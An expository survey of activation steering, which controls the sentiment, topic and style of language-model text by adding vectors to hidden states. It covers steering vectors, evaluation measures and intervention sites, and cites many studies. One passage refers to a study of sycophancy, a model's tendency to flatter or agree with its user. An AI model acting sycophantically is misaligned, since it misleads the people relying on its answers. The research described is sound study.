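# Controlling sentiment, topic and other high-level attributes of language-model text through latent-space interventions

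## Text attributes and the hidden states of a language model

Latent-space intervention methods control what a language model writes by changing numbers inside the model while it generates text, without changing the prompt. Researchers also call these methods activation steering or activation engineering. They use them mainly to control properties of a whole passage, such as whether it is positive or negative, what it is about, and how simple or formal it is. The usual alternatives are to ask for the property in the prompt or to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples that have the property.

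In an early example, Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Plug and Play Language Models*, gave a 345-million-parameter version of GPT-2 the words "The chicken" to continue. Without intervention, the text moved from a grill to a building project in Portland. When they pushed the model's internal states toward positive sentiment, it wrote a restaurant review with phrases such as "delicious" and "superbly fresh". When they pushed toward negative sentiment, it turned "chicken" into "chickenpox" and went on to describe a bad flu season. The push made negative text more likely in general, and "chickenpox" was one way to begin such text, though nobody had chosen that word.

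### How a transformer writes

Nearly all current language models are transformers, neural networks that process text as a sequence of tokens, each a word or part of a word. Common words are usually single tokens, while rarer ones are split into several. In *Steering with Multilingual Lexicons for Sentiment Control in Low-Resource Languages*, Laurent, Al Kautsar and colleagues (2026) give the example of "abhorrence", which the tokenizer of the open model Qwen3 splits into "ab", "hor" and "rence". A model may therefore need three steps to write one word of strong sentiment.

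The model works with the probability of each token given the tokens before it, and the probability of a whole text x is the product of these:

p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · …

To compute one of these factors, the model first converts each token into a vector, a list of typically a few thousand numbers in models with several billion parameters. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to the vector at every position. Part of what a layer adds depends on that position alone, and part comes from attention, which brings in information from other positions. The vector at one position after one layer is called a hidden state, written h.

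Each token in these models can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) illustrates this with two sentences, "The bar closes at 4" and "The bar is made of metal". The hidden state at "bar" is the same in both, because the words that show whether it means a pub or a rod come later. For the same reason, an intervention on one hidden state can influence every later token but no earlier one.

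After the last layer, the model multiplies the hidden state at the latest position by a large matrix and obtains one number for each token in its vocabulary. These numbers are the logits. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities that sum to one:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

where zᵢ is the logit of token i. A decoding rule then picks the next token. The greedy rule takes the most probable one, while sampling draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, often after discarding the unlikely tokens. The chosen token joins the end of the text and the procedure starts again, until the model produces an end marker or reaches a length limit. Along the way the model keeps intermediate results for the earlier tokens and reuses them, so the effects of a change to an early hidden state can persist for the rest of the passage.

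An invented example shows what an intervention can do at this last stage. Suppose the text so far is "The soup was" and the only possible next tokens are "cold", "good" and "excellent", with logits of 2, 1 and 0. Softmax gives them probabilities of about 67, 24 and 9 per cent. If an intervention lowers the logit of "cold" by one and raises the other two by one, the probabilities become about 21, 58 and 21 per cent. Sampling still picks "cold" about one time in five, while the greedy rule now always picks "good" instead of "cold".

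### The basic intervention

The simplest way to bring about such a shift is to add a fixed vector to the hidden state:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the model's hidden state at some layer and position, and v is the steering vector, which has as many entries as h and points in the direction of the attribute. Researchers usually obtain v by subtracting the average hidden state of examples without the attribute from the average of examples with it. The steering strength is α. A value of zero has no effect, and a negative value pushes toward the opposite attribute, for instance from positive sentiment to negative. The result, h′, replaces h and passes through the remaining layers, which turn the shift into a change in the logits.

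The formula does not specify which layers to change, at which positions, or whether to change all the entries of h or only some. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, a study of steering in summarisation, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) added the full vector at middle-to-late layers. Laurent and colleagues changed only selected entries of the hidden state, and only at the latest token, because unrestricted changes often produced gibberish in two of their three models.

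The same value of the strength α may produce very different interventions in different papers, because its effect depends on the length of v and on the length of the hidden states before the intervention. Laurent and colleagues measured typical hidden-state lengths of about 25 in Llama-3.2-3B, about 1,150 in Qwen3-4B and more than 10,000 in Gemma-3-4B.

### What counts as an attribute

An attribute is a property of a stretch of text as a whole. Dathathri and colleagues give the idea a compact form. If a is the attribute and x the text, the aim of control is to sample from

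p(x | a) ∝ p(x) · p(a | x)

that is, from the texts the model would have written anyway, reweighted by how probable it is that each has the attribute. The term p(a | x) is a judgement on a passage, whereas the model produces the passage one token at a time. Dathathri and colleagues had to bridge this gap with an approximation: at each step, their sentiment method considered only how the next token would change the score of the text so far.

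Sentiment and topic are the two attributes that researchers steer most often. Sentiment is a positive or negative opinion or feeling, usually directed at something, while topic is subject matter. Pang, Lee and Vaithyanathan (2002), in *Thumbs up?*, compared the two as problems for automatic classification. They asked two computer science students to list words that would give away a positive or a negative film review. Counting the words on each student's list classified 58 and 64 per cent of reviews correctly, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Their best trained classifier reached 82.9 per cent, below the 90 per cent or more that others had reported for some topic categories. Sentiment is harder to classify because a sentence can be negative without containing an obviously negative word, as in their example "How could anyone sit through this movie?"

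In the same experiments, one classifier was much more accurate when it recorded only whether a word appeared in a review (82.9 per cent) than when it recorded how often (72.8 per cent). Earlier work on topics had found the reverse. Pang and colleagues guessed that topic rests mostly on particular content words that writers repeat, but said that this remained to be verified. The guess is plausible, and it matters for control because a crude method can move a text toward a topic by repeating a few nouns. But topic involves more than a fixed list of words. When Dathathri and colleagues raised the probability of a list of science words, related words outside the list also became more frequent.

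Sentiment and topic both come in degrees. A text can be mildly or extremely enthusiastic, and a news article can be partly about Congress and partly about economic growth. It is harder to steer text to a chosen degree of an attribute than to shift it in a chosen direction. *SENSESHIFT* (2026), which treats sentiment as continuous, found that steering vectors gave near-zero or negative correlations and accuracies of only 0.28 to 0.39 on sentence-level sentiment, often worse than prompting the same model.

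The definition needs testing on text whose sentiment differs from that of its individual words. A short example is "not bad", which is mildly positive even though its only word with an obvious polarity is negative. Treating sentiment as a property of the whole phrase gives the right answer, while any method that scores words separately gets it wrong. Such errors may matter little over a long text. Pang and colleagues marked every word that followed a negation, and removing the marks made their classifiers only slightly worse on average.

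Sarcasm is harder to fit into the definition. In "Another two-hour delay. Wonderful.", the sentence about the delay is neutral and the only evaluative word is positive, yet the remark is a complaint. Its polarity depends on the reader knowing that people dislike delays. An attribute like this is a property that a competent reader would assign to the passage, and readers with different knowledge may assign different ones.

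A restaurant review that praises the food and criticizes the service may have no overall sentiment, because it contains two opinions about two things. A single score would average them to near zero, the same score a neutral description of the menu would get. An accurate labeling needs two labels, one for each target. Such a review is easy to confuse with what Pang and colleagues call a "thwarted expectations" narrative, in which a writer gives mostly evidence for one judgment and then reaches the opposite one. One of their reviewers calls a Spice Girls film awful and its plot a mess, then admits to having loved it. That review is positive overall, even though most of its words are negative.

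Turney (2002), in *Thumbs Up or Thumbs Down?*, classified reviews by extracting two-word phrases, scoring each by how much more often it occurred on the web near "excellent" than near "poor", and averaging the scores. A five-star review of *Pearl Harbor* came out negative, at −0.378, partly because "sick feeling", which described the reviewer's dread at knowing what was about to happen, scored −8.308. An average over phrases cannot separate opinion from subject matter, because both draw on the same vocabulary. The method classified 84 per cent of car reviews correctly but only 66 per cent of film reviews. Turney suggested that good parts usually add up to a good car, whereas an evil character does not make a bad film. Adding a constant to every film review's score did not help, because negative reviews mention pleasant things too.

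The definition still fits these cases with two amendments. An attribute is a property that readers assign to a stretch of text as a whole, and they often assign sentiment relative to a target. Individual tokens are evidence of an attribute, but they can be misleading.

### How researchers score control

The simplest way to measure whether an intervention has worked is to count words. Braun and colleagues scored topical focus partly by the share of tokens in a summary that matched the top words of the target topic, and sentiment partly with VADER, a lexicon of rated words with some rules for negation and emphasis. The obvious weakness is that repeating the right words can raise the score. They found that strong steering does make the model repeat words associated with the attribute, although at the highest strength they tested, the text broke down so far that the topic scores fell as well.

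A trained classifier is a separate model that has learned from labelled texts to assign a class such as positive or negative. It picks up more than a word list can, but it also picks up the biases of its training data. If it has only two labels, it must assign one of them even to neutral text. Dathathri and colleagues measured sentiment with both a classifier trained on film reviews and human annotators. For unmodified GPT-2, the classifier found the target sentiment in 52.2 per cent of texts and the annotators in 19.3 per cent. The figures are not strictly comparable, because the annotators compared texts in pairs and could answer "neither". But the classifier's figure is close to the 50 per cent expected by chance, so it is no evidence of sentiment in the text. With their full method, which also selected the best of several samples, the figures were closer, at 78.8 per cent for the classifier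 and 73.7 per cent for the annotators.

Human raters can catch irony and nonsense, but human evaluation is expensive. *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* (2026) has the largest human evaluation among these studies, with more than 7,000 ratings from 190 people. For five of the six emotions tested, raters perceived stronger emotion as steering strength increased. Smaller studies often rely on a few annotators or on the researchers themselves. What raters notice also depends on the questions they are given.

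Most recent work therefore uses another language model to score the text, and the meaning of the score depends on the written instructions that model receives. *Beyond Linear Steering* (2025) had GPT-4o-mini rate only the presence of the target attribute, from 0 to 10, and told it that a factually wrong answer could still earn a 10. A text that repeats one cheerful phrase could therefore score highly. *Model Directions, Not Words* (2025) instead had the judge pick the text that best fitted a topic description. A steered text can win this comparison while barely fitting the topic, if the alternative fits even less. To avoid rewarding poor text that merely contains the concept, the steering benchmark AxBench has the judge rate the concept, fluency and instruction-following separately, each from 0 to 2. Jørgensen and Hansen adopted all three ratings.

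*On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) compared the scores of its judge, a language model with 32 billion parameters, with human scores for about 1,200 texts. Agreement was measured with kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 when two raters always agree. It was 0.78 for the presence of the concept, 0.62 for fluency and 0.46 for following instructions. Much of the disagreement about instructions came from responses that defined the word "belief" when the prompt was to "explain a belief". The judge gave these full marks and the humans did not. The human raters were the researchers themselves, though they did not know which method had produced each text. *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors* reports a closer match, with model ratings following the human trends, including the loss of clarity at high strength. The two results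 are compatible, because a judge can capture the average effect of increasing α and still misjudge a fair number of individual texts.

### Perplexity, repetition and diversity

A text can have the right attribute and be unreadable, so studies of control also measure quality. The standard measure is perplexity, which expresses how surprising a text is to a language model:

PPL(x) = exp( −(1/n) · Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) )

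where n is the number of tokens. A perplexity of 40 means that the scoring model was on average as uncertain as if it had been choosing evenly among 40 tokens. Lower values are supposed to indicate more natural text. Researchers generally compute the figure with a model other than the steered one, or with the original model before steering, because the intervention has altered the steered model's own probabilities.

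Perplexity is a seriously flawed measure of fluency in this setting because repetitive text is very predictable. In experiments on eight models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, Macocco and colleagues found a rank correlation of zero between perplexity and their judge's fluency scores. One model, steered toward the concept "carrot", kept repeating "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot", which is the kind of text that can have a low perplexity. Inventive prose, such as a fine-tuned model's comparison of a soft rustle to a sock sliding across a drawer, raises perplexity without being less fluent.

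Perplexity can miss a loss of fluency caused by changing a model's hidden states. In the 2019 sentiment experiments of Dathathri and colleagues, changing the hidden states without selecting among samples left perplexity almost the same, at 41.8 compared with 42.1 for the unmodified model, but human ratings of fluency fell from 3.54 to 2.79 on a five-point scale.

Direct measures of repetition do better here. The type-token ratio is the number of different words in a text divided by the total number of words. Distinct-n is the same ratio for runs of n words, so Distinct-2 counts different word pairs. The carrot sentence has ten words, six of them different, so its type-token ratio is 0.6. Writing it twice doubles the word count but adds no new words, so the ratio drops to 0.3, and Distinct-2 falls from 0.67 to 0.37. In Macocco and colleagues' data, the type-token ratio correlated with judged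 fluency at 0.81. They caution that it works because current methods fail so crudely, and that it may miss subtler damage. The ratio also falls as any text gets longer, so a fair comparison needs texts of similar length.

A steered model might write a hundred fluent paragraphs that are nearly identical, so diversity across texts needs to be measured separately from repetition within one. Some loss of diversity is unavoidable, because texts that must all be about carrots will resemble one another. Dathathri and colleagues computed distinct-n scores over all the samples for an attribute together, which catches wording repeated between texts. Macocco and colleagues represented each text's meaning as a vector and measured the average similarity between vectors. None of these measures tests whether a text is true.

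### One vector, added everywhere

Written with a subscript t for the position of each token, the basic intervention is

h′ₜ = hₜ + αv for every t

Most methods for controlling sentiment and topic share two features. First, they represent the whole attribute with a single list of numbers, v, which has to cover everything that makes a text positive, from the word "delicious" to a rhetorical question. Turney's method similarly reduced a whole review to one average. Second, they make the same change throughout the text. Although the hidden state hₜ differs from token to token, the αv added to it is the same at "the" as at "delicious".

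## Aggregate representations of sentiment and topic

A single vector v can stand for sentiment only if a model stores sentiment in much the same way whatever the text is about. Steering methods therefore rely on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that models represent properties of their input as directions in the space of hidden states. For sentiment, it predicts that one direction separates positive from negative text, and that the position of a hidden state along it shows how positive the text is. If v has length one, this position is the dot product

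s = h · v = h₁v₁ + h₂v₂ + … + h_d v_d

where d is the number of entries in the hidden state h.

Researchers can test whether such a direction lets them read sentiment from a hidden state by checking whether s predicts the sentiment of the text. They can test whether it lets them control sentiment by changing s and checking whether the model's output changes too. A direction that passes the first test may still fail the second. For example, if the positive reviews in a collection happen to contain more exclamation marks, a direction that tracks exclamation marks will predict sentiment well, but adding it to the hidden states may only produce more exclamation marks.

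### The search for a sentiment direction

Early evidence came from a recurrent network, which reads text in order and keeps one running state. Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained one on 82 million Amazon product reviews. Its only task was to predict the next byte, which in English is usually the next character. The state had 4,096 entries, or units, and one turned out to track sentiment. A threshold on that unit alone classified 92.30 per cent of IMDB film reviews correctly, compared with 92.88 per cent for a classifier using all 4,096 units. Such a unit is the simplest case of a direction, where v has a single non-zero entry.

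To test the unit's causal effect, Radford and colleagues held it at 1 or −1 at every step while the network wrote new reviews. At 1, the network produced lines such as "Best hammock ever!", and at −1, "A waste of time and money." They printed a sample of these reviews but did not report a success rate. All the sampled negative reviews contained negative sentences, but some also contained positive ones. One opened with "Great little item", followed by a complaint that it was hard to put on a crib. Holding the unit at −1 therefore made a negative review likely but did not rule out positive sentences.

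Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, looked for a sentiment direction in transformers, using GPT-2 and Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. They filled the template "I thought this movie was ADJECTIVE, I VERBed it" with positive or negative words, collected the hidden states at the adjectives, and derived a direction in five ways:

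- The difference of means subtracts the average negative state from the average positive one.
- K-means sorts the states into two clusters without using the labels, and takes the line between the cluster centres.
- Principal component analysis (PCA) takes the direction along which the states vary most.
- Logistic regression trains a classifier and uses its weights.
- Distributed alignment search trains the direction itself, so that changing the hidden state along it changes the model's prediction as much as possible.

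The five directions were similar. In the first layer of GPT-2 small, any two of them had a cosine similarity between 0.73 and 0.99, where 1 means that two vectors point the same way and 0 means that they are at right angles. The cosine similarity between any of the five and a random direction was at most about 0.02.

To test whether sentiment can be read from each direction, Tigges and colleagues took tokens from ordinary web text with hidden states at the far ends of the direction and had GPT-4 label them as positive, negative or neutral. To test whether the direction causally affects the model's predictions, they used activation patching. They ran a model on two prompts of opposite sentiment, such as "This movie was great" and "This movie was terrible", and replaced the value of s in one run with its value from the other, leaving the rest of the hidden state unchanged. They then counted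 how often the model's prediction switched between positive and negative. The table gives the results as percentages.

| Method | Sentiment read correctly (GPT-2 small) | Predictions flipped, template reviews (Pythia-1.4b) | Predictions flipped, real reviews (Pythia-1.4b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 80 | 81.8 | 17.4 |
| K-means | 78 | 72.7 | 14.8 |
| PCA | 81 | 72.7 | 12.3 |
| Logistic regression | 89 | 86.4 | 16.8 |
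| Distributed alignment search | 86 | 100.0 | 53.5 |
| Random direction | – | 0.0 | 0.6 |

Sentiment could be read fairly well from all five directions, but patching along four of them rarely flipped the prediction on real reviews. The reading and patching figures come from different models, so the gap between them is only suggestive. But the drop from template to real reviews occurred within one model, and it affected the difference of means, the most common way to compute steering vectors. Distributed alignment search did much better, as one would expect of a method trained to change predictions, though Tigges and colleagues warn that it may overfit. Steering could still work despite the low figures, because patching changes s in only one layer and only to its value in the other prompt, whereas a large steering strength α can move it much further.

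The direction also reflects more than the polarity of single words. In phrases such as "Don't doubt it", the reading at "doubt" was negative in the first layer of GPT-2 small but positive by the tenth, evidently because the model had combined the word with its negation. This happened in 89 per cent of 27 examples when the direction was found by difference of means.

Transformers also seem to build summaries of sentiment on their own. Tigges and colleagues gave Pythia-2.8b film reviews that it could already classify correctly and removed the sentiment component from every token at every layer. Accuracy fell from 100 to 62 per cent, where guessing would give about 50. Removing it only at commas caused nearly half of that loss, lowering accuracy to 82 per cent, although a comma has no sentiment. The model had apparently stored the sentiment of the preceding phrase at the commas for later use.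 Removing random directions had almost no effect.

These experiments suggest that sentiment can be read from a direction that also causally affects the model's output, at least in small models and mostly on film reviews. They don't show whether it is the only such direction. Tigges and colleagues suspected that they had found the main component of several related directions, which a finer analysis could separate.

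### Codes for whole sentences

An aggregate representation can also come from a separate network, such as an autoencoder. Its encoder compresses a sentence into a short list of numbers, called a code, and its decoder is trained to reconstruct the sentence from the code alone. To make a sentence more positive, one encodes it, moves the code toward the region where positive sentences lie, and decodes the result. However, the new code may fall in an empty region that the decoder has not learned to handle.

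The variational autoencoder reduces this risk with an extra term in its training objective, which keeps the codes close to a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. Zhang, Carvalho and Freitas (2025) explain in *Bridging Compositional and Distributional Semantics* that this gives a smooth space in which one can interpolate between sentences or add and subtract their codes. Most of the work they survey on sentiment uses short texts. Optimus, a model Zhang (2026) describes in *Formal Semantic Control over Language Models*, uses BERT as the encoder and GPT-2 as the decoder. The decoder starts with only the code and a marker for the beginning of the sentence, so the code has to carry everything that distinguishes the sentence from others.

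*Controllable Text Generation via Probability Density Estimation in the Latent Space* (2022) presents PriorControl, a method that combines an autoencoder with a normalising flow, a trained transformation that can be exactly reversed. In the autoencoder's original space, the codes for positive sentences may form a curved or otherwise irregular region whose average lies outside it. The flow reshapes the space so that the codes for each attribute form a simple Gaussian cloud, whose average is also its densest point.

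The method works in three steps. First, an encoder turns each training sentence into a code x. A small network turns x into a prefix, a set of vectors that an unmodified language model treats like the states of earlier text, and training continues until the model can reproduce the sentence from it. Next comes the flow F, which maps x to a new point z = F(x). Training maximises the probability of the codes for each attribute a:

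log p(x | a) = log π(F(x) | a) + log |det(dF/dx)|

Here π(z | a) is a Gaussian with a mean μₐ and spread σₐ specific to a. The last term measures how much F stretches or squeezes the space around x, and is needed to keep the probabilities valid.

The final step generates text. The method draws a point near the mean of the desired attribute, reverses the flow, and passes the resulting code to the language model:

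z = μₐ + λσₐε,  x = F⁻¹(z)

where ε is random Gaussian noise and λ sets how far from the mean the point may fall. The text is new, so there is no original sentence to edit.

On 35 prompts, a classifier found the intended sentiment in 97.1 per cent of PriorControl's texts and the intended topic (world news, sport, business or science and technology) in 95.9 per cent. The method of Dathathri and colleagues scored 80.0 and 70.6 per cent. Human raters also preferred PriorControl to the two other methods they judged, giving it 4.05 out of 5 for sentiment and 4.10 for topic, but their agreement was modest (kappa 0.31).

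Sentiment was most reliable and the text least varied at λ = 0, where there is no noise and every text for an attribute starts from the same code, the mean. At λ = 1, 78.7 per cent of the texts meant to be positive were classified as positive, and the average distinct-n score, a measure of diversity, was 64.9. At λ = 0, the share of positive texts rose to 99.9 per cent and the distinct-n score fell to 49.9.

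The code can also mix two attributes. A point at weight w between the means for negative and positive sentiment is

z = wμ₋ + (1 − w)μ₊

At w = 1, the classifier called 99.2 per cent of texts negative, at 0.5 it called 66.4 per cent negative, and at 0 only 13.7 per cent. The weight therefore gives coarse control. It sets how likely a text is to be negative, but does not specify, for example, that the first half of a review should be negative and the second half positive. The weight can also be slightly above 1. The formula can be rewritten as μ₋ + (w − 1)(μ₋ − μ₊), so a weight of 1.1 starts at the negative mean and moves a little further from the positive one. This is the same calculation as steering with a difference of means, applied to codes instead of hidden states. Moving away from the competing attribute raised the sentiment score from 97.1 to 99.7 per cent.

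### Vectors from a model's own hidden states

Most recent methods dispense with the separate encoder and build v from the hidden states of the language model itself. The simplest is Activation Addition, which uses one pair of prompts. Laurent and colleagues give the example

v = h("Love") − h("Hate")

The subtraction removes whatever the two hidden states have in common, such as the fact that each word names a strong feeling. Every difference between them stays in v, including differences unrelated to sentiment, such as how common each word is and which words tend to follow it.

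Contrastive Activation Addition reduces this problem by averaging the differences over many pairs. Style vectors do not need pairs. They subtract the average hidden state of sentences in all other categories from the average for the desired category. For two categories with n examples each, pairing makes no difference to the arithmetic, because

(1/n) Σᵢ (pᵢ − qᵢ) = p̄ − q̄

where pᵢ and qᵢ are the hidden states for the positive and negative examples and a bar marks an average. Pairs are still useful when the examples are being written, because they make it easier to give both sides the same subject matter.

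An invented example shows what averaging removes. Suppose a hidden state has only three entries, for sentiment, food and length. In the first pair, the positive text is also more about food than the negative one, and the difference is (2, 1, 1). In the second pair the positive text is less about food, and the difference is (2, −1, 1). The average is

v = ½ [(2, 1, 1) + (2, −1, 1)] = (2, 0, 1)

The food entry cancels because it differed between the pairs. The length entry remains because the positive text was longer in both pairs. A model steered with this vector would write text that is more positive and probably longer. Adding more pairs would not help if their positive texts were also longer. Matching the lengths would fix this, as would including pairs in which the negative text is longer.

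Entries in real hidden states aren't labeled this way, so a confound is much harder to spot. The vector's contents also depend on which text is subtracted. Tigges and colleagues found a separate direction for emotionally charged words, whether positive or negative. If e stands for emotional charge and y for sentiment, a positive text contributes roughly e + y and a negative one e − y. Subtracting the negative text from the positive one cancels e and leaves 2y. Subtracting neutral text, which has neither, leaves e + y, so the vector should make the output more positive and more emotional.

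Topic requires more care than sentiment because it has no natural opposite. A vector for sport has to come from comparing texts about sport with other texts, usually on a mixture of topics. If the other texts are about banking and tax, the vector may include everything that distinguishes leisure from business, and text steered with it could drift toward other leisure topics such as cookery. A comparison with texts about music and film would give a different vector for sport.

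In-Context Vectors also start from differences between pairs, such as "Zero stars, I hate it." and "Five stars, I love it.", but combine them with PCA. In the invented example, PCA applied directly to the two differences gives the direction (2, 0, 1), the same as the average. However, many standard PCA programs first subtract the average from the data, a step that is easy to overlook. This would leave (0, 1, 0) and (0, −1, 0), so the main direction would represent food. PCA also doesn't determine the direction's sign, so one has to check which end represents positive sentiment.

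Laurent and colleagues used a sentiment lexicon instead of example sentences. People had rated its words and short phrases from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive), and the researchers kept those rated above 0.8 or below 0.2. They ran each entry through the model without context and averaged the hidden states of its tokens, so that a word split into several tokens still gave one vector. The steering vector v was the difference between the averages for the positive and negative entries. In the multilingual version, the lists contained words from 11 languages. This v is highly aggregated, pooling tokens, words and languages, but it worked better than an English vector for most of the less widely supported languages. Because the entries have no context, the average cannot include sentiment that emerges only in a sentence, as in a rhetorical question.

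Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) break hidden states into smaller pieces before combining them. An SAE rewrites each hidden state as a sum of features, of which only a few out of many thousands are active at a time, and each feature has its own direction in the hidden-state space. Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip Per Token*, used SAEs to build vectors for toxicity, fear and sadness. For each feature i, they calculated how much more active it was on average in texts with the attribute (P) than in matched neutral texts (N):

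Δᵢ = mean of fᵢ over P − mean of fᵢ over N

They selected the K features with the largest differences, added up their directions, and scaled the sum to length one. They describe weighting each feature in proportion to how well it distinguishes the attribute, but their formula gives all K the same weight.

The selection step discards small differences, which may remove some noise that a plain average would keep, but it does not remove a consistent confound. If the positive texts are always longer and the SAE has a feature for length, that feature will have a large Δᵢ and may well be selected. Unlike with a plain average, a researcher can look through the list of features and leave that one out. However, SAEs learn their features without labels, and Zhang and colleagues caution that the features may not match the attribute one wants to control.

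### How much of sentiment one direction captures

Du, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*, measured how much an average of this kind leaves out. They had GPT-4o invent everyday events, such as a restaurant changing the time of a reservation, and kept 221. GPT-4o then wrote a positive and a negative version of each event in each of four tones (formal, casual, enthusiastic and restrained) and for each of four audiences (specialists, the general public, children and peers), for a total of 3,536 texts. The two versions in a pair shared an event and a tone or audience, so the difference between their hidden states should mainly reflect sentiment.

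Du and colleagues averaged the differences from 155 of the events to obtain a sentiment direction, and tested it on 33 others. In Llama, Mistral and Gemma models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, the average difference for the new events pointed in almost the same direction, with median cosine similarities of 0.953 to 0.975. The direction matched individual pairs much less well, accounting for only 17 to 30 per cent of the squared length of a typical difference. In the invented example, the figure is 83 per cent, because (2, 0, 1) is close to both (2, 1, 1) and (2, −1, 1).

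The two results are compatible because averaging over many events cancels what is specific to each. Two averages can therefore agree closely even when neither resembles the pairs it was computed from. These models thus have a shared sentiment direction, but most of the change from a negative text to its positive counterpart lies outside it.

After removing the shared direction, Du and colleagues could still tell above chance which tone or audience a difference came from, so part of the remainder is systematic. Erasing three dimensions associated with tone roughly halved their measures of tone in new texts, while erasing three random dimensions had no effect. The model seems to represent the contrast between good and bad news somewhat differently in a formal report than in a casual message.

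These leftover components can also change what the model writes. Du and colleagues prompted Llama for a sentence in one tone, such as formal, and added a vector for another, such as casual. They had first removed the vector's component along the sentiment direction. GPT-4o judged the steered text closer to the target tone than four alternatives, including no intervention and a random vector, in 92.8 per cent of 608 comparisons. The sentiment stayed as requested in 150 of 152 texts. A second model judge gave nearly the same result.

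Because every tone occurred equally often in the positive and negative texts, tone largely cancelled out of the average. If the praise in a collection were casual and the complaints formal, tone would remain in the sentiment vector, like length in the invented example, and steering toward positive sentiment would also make the text more casual. However, all the texts in the main experiments were synthetic, and natural reviews vary in more ways than anyone can balance. The generation tests also used only Llama.

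### A vector for a single sentence

These results might suggest that a single vector is too crude to hold the details of a text. Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022), in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, showed that it need not be. They looked for vectors that would make GPT-2, in its version with 117 million parameters, write one particular sentence. Instead of averaging hidden states, they started from a random vector z and adjusted it by gradient descent, a method of repeated small improvements, to make the target sentence x as probable as possible:

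ẑ = argmax_z Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, z)

They left the model unchanged. To test a vector, they gave the model only a start marker, added the vector to its hidden states, and picked the most likely token at each step (greedy decoding). They scored the output with BLEU, which measures overlap with the target text in runs of up to four words and equals 100 for an exact copy.

Adding the vector at the sixth of twelve layers gave a score of 100 across sentences from film dialogue, books, news and Wikipedia. The vector was the same at every token, yet the model produced a different, correct token each time. This is possible because the hidden state changes as the text grows, so the same vector can have a different effect at each step. Adding it only at the first step worked almost as well, with a score of 99.8, since later tokens can attend to the altered state. The score fell to 34.0 when the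 vector was added at the input embeddings and to 6.7 when it was added just before the logits.

The vector is large enough to hold this information, since its 768 numbers take up 1,536 bytes at 16-bit precision and a text of 128 words needs only about 900. Shorter vectors did worse, especially on long sentences, with BLEU scores of 83.3 for 384 numbers and 43.4 for 192. Sentences with shuffled words were harder to recover than real ones, and random tokens were harder still, so the method also relies on what the model has learned about English.

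For each sentence in one group, Subramani and colleagues found eight different vectors from eight random starting points and averaged them. The average still reproduced the sentence almost perfectly, with a score of 99.4. When they instead averaged the vectors for two different sentences, "all was hot and good." and "when it finally came, my turkey sandwich was kinda blah.", the model wrote "all was good", leaving out the heat, the sandwich and the disappointment.

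They also built a sentiment vector in this space by subtracting the average sentence vector of 100 negative restaurant reviews from that of 100 positive ones. Adding it to the vector for "the desserts were very bland." had no effect at strengths up to 1, but at 1.5 changed the sentence to "the desserts were very tasty." Subtracting it from the vector for "the taste is excellent!" made the model repeat "bitter taste" at a strength of 1.5, but produced "the taste is unpleasant." at 2. In the successful edits, the subject came from the original sentence's vector, and the sentiment vector changed the sentiment without specifying which word would express it.

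The comparison suggests that much of the coarseness of sentiment vectors comes from averaging over different texts, since vectors of the same size can specify a whole sentence. But optimising a vector is not a practical way to control individual words, because it requires the complete target sentence in advance. The experiments also used one small model, with no prompt and no random sampling. When Subramani and colleagues drew 24 new vectors at random from the range covered by known sentences, only five produced full sentences.

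Averaging cannot be the only reason a vector shifts sentiment in general instead of producing a particular sentence. Activation Addition uses a single pair of prompts without averaging, but h("Love") − h("Hate") still makes text more positive without determining the exact wording. Its vector comes from hidden states that the model computed while reading two words, whereas Subramani and colleagues searched for a vector that would produce a specific text.

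## Interventions applied across the whole model

Once researchers have a steering vector, they must decide where to add it. Most use a model-wide intervention, which applies one fixed rule throughout the text. The rule can cover all tokens, many layers, or the weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training.

An intervention on all tokens adds the vector at every position, often in a single layer. An intervention on many layers changes a hidden state several times as it passes through the model. A change to the weights affects all the text the model processes or generates until someone reverses it.

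*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), a study of sycophancy (a model's tendency to flatter or agree with its user), includes both an all-layer and an all-token intervention. For the all-layer version, the researchers computed a difference of means for each layer ℓ and added all the vectors at once, with a single strength α:

h′_ℓ = h_ℓ + α c_ℓ v_ℓ for every layer ℓ

The weights c_ℓ set how much of the change each layer receives. The late layers dominated when the vectors kept their natural lengths, so the researchers also tried two versions that measured each layer's shift in effect-size units. In the all-token version, which served as a control, they added random vectors at every position but only in layer 15. The two designs are hard to compare at equal α because shifts in successive layers accumulate.

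Changing the hidden states can have the same effect as changing the weights. Many layers have a bias, a constant vector that they add to their output at every token. Adding αv to that bias is equivalent to adding αv to the layer's output at every token.

### Which positions to change

Suppose the prompt is "The soup was" and the model continues with "very good". It picks "very" using the hidden state at "was", and "good" using the hidden state at "very". Researchers usually choose among four sets of positions:

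- Shifting all prompt tokens changes how the model represents "The soup was". It affects the choice of "very" directly, through the state at "was", and all later words through attention.
- Shifting only the last prompt token changes the state at "was". It has the same direct effect on the first output word, but later words can pick up the change only by attending to that one position or by following from a different first word.
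- Shifting all output tokens begins with the state at "very". The prompt keeps its original representation and the first output word stays the same. A program that shifts the latest position at every step also covers "was", and therefore the first word.
- Shifting all tokens does all of this together. Each new state receives the shift directly and also draws on earlier states that already carry it.

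These differences depend on the layer. After the last layer, no attention remains to carry information between positions, so a shift there affects only the choice of the next token, and shifting the state at "soup" would have no effect.

Existing methods intervene at different token positions. Cheng and Amo Alonso (2024) note in *LiSeCo* that ReFT, which learns an edit to a model's representations, intervenes only on the prompt, whereas AcT, which learns a map from one distribution of hidden states to another, intervenes on the token being generated. In their own tests of Activation Addition, they added the vector only at the first token.

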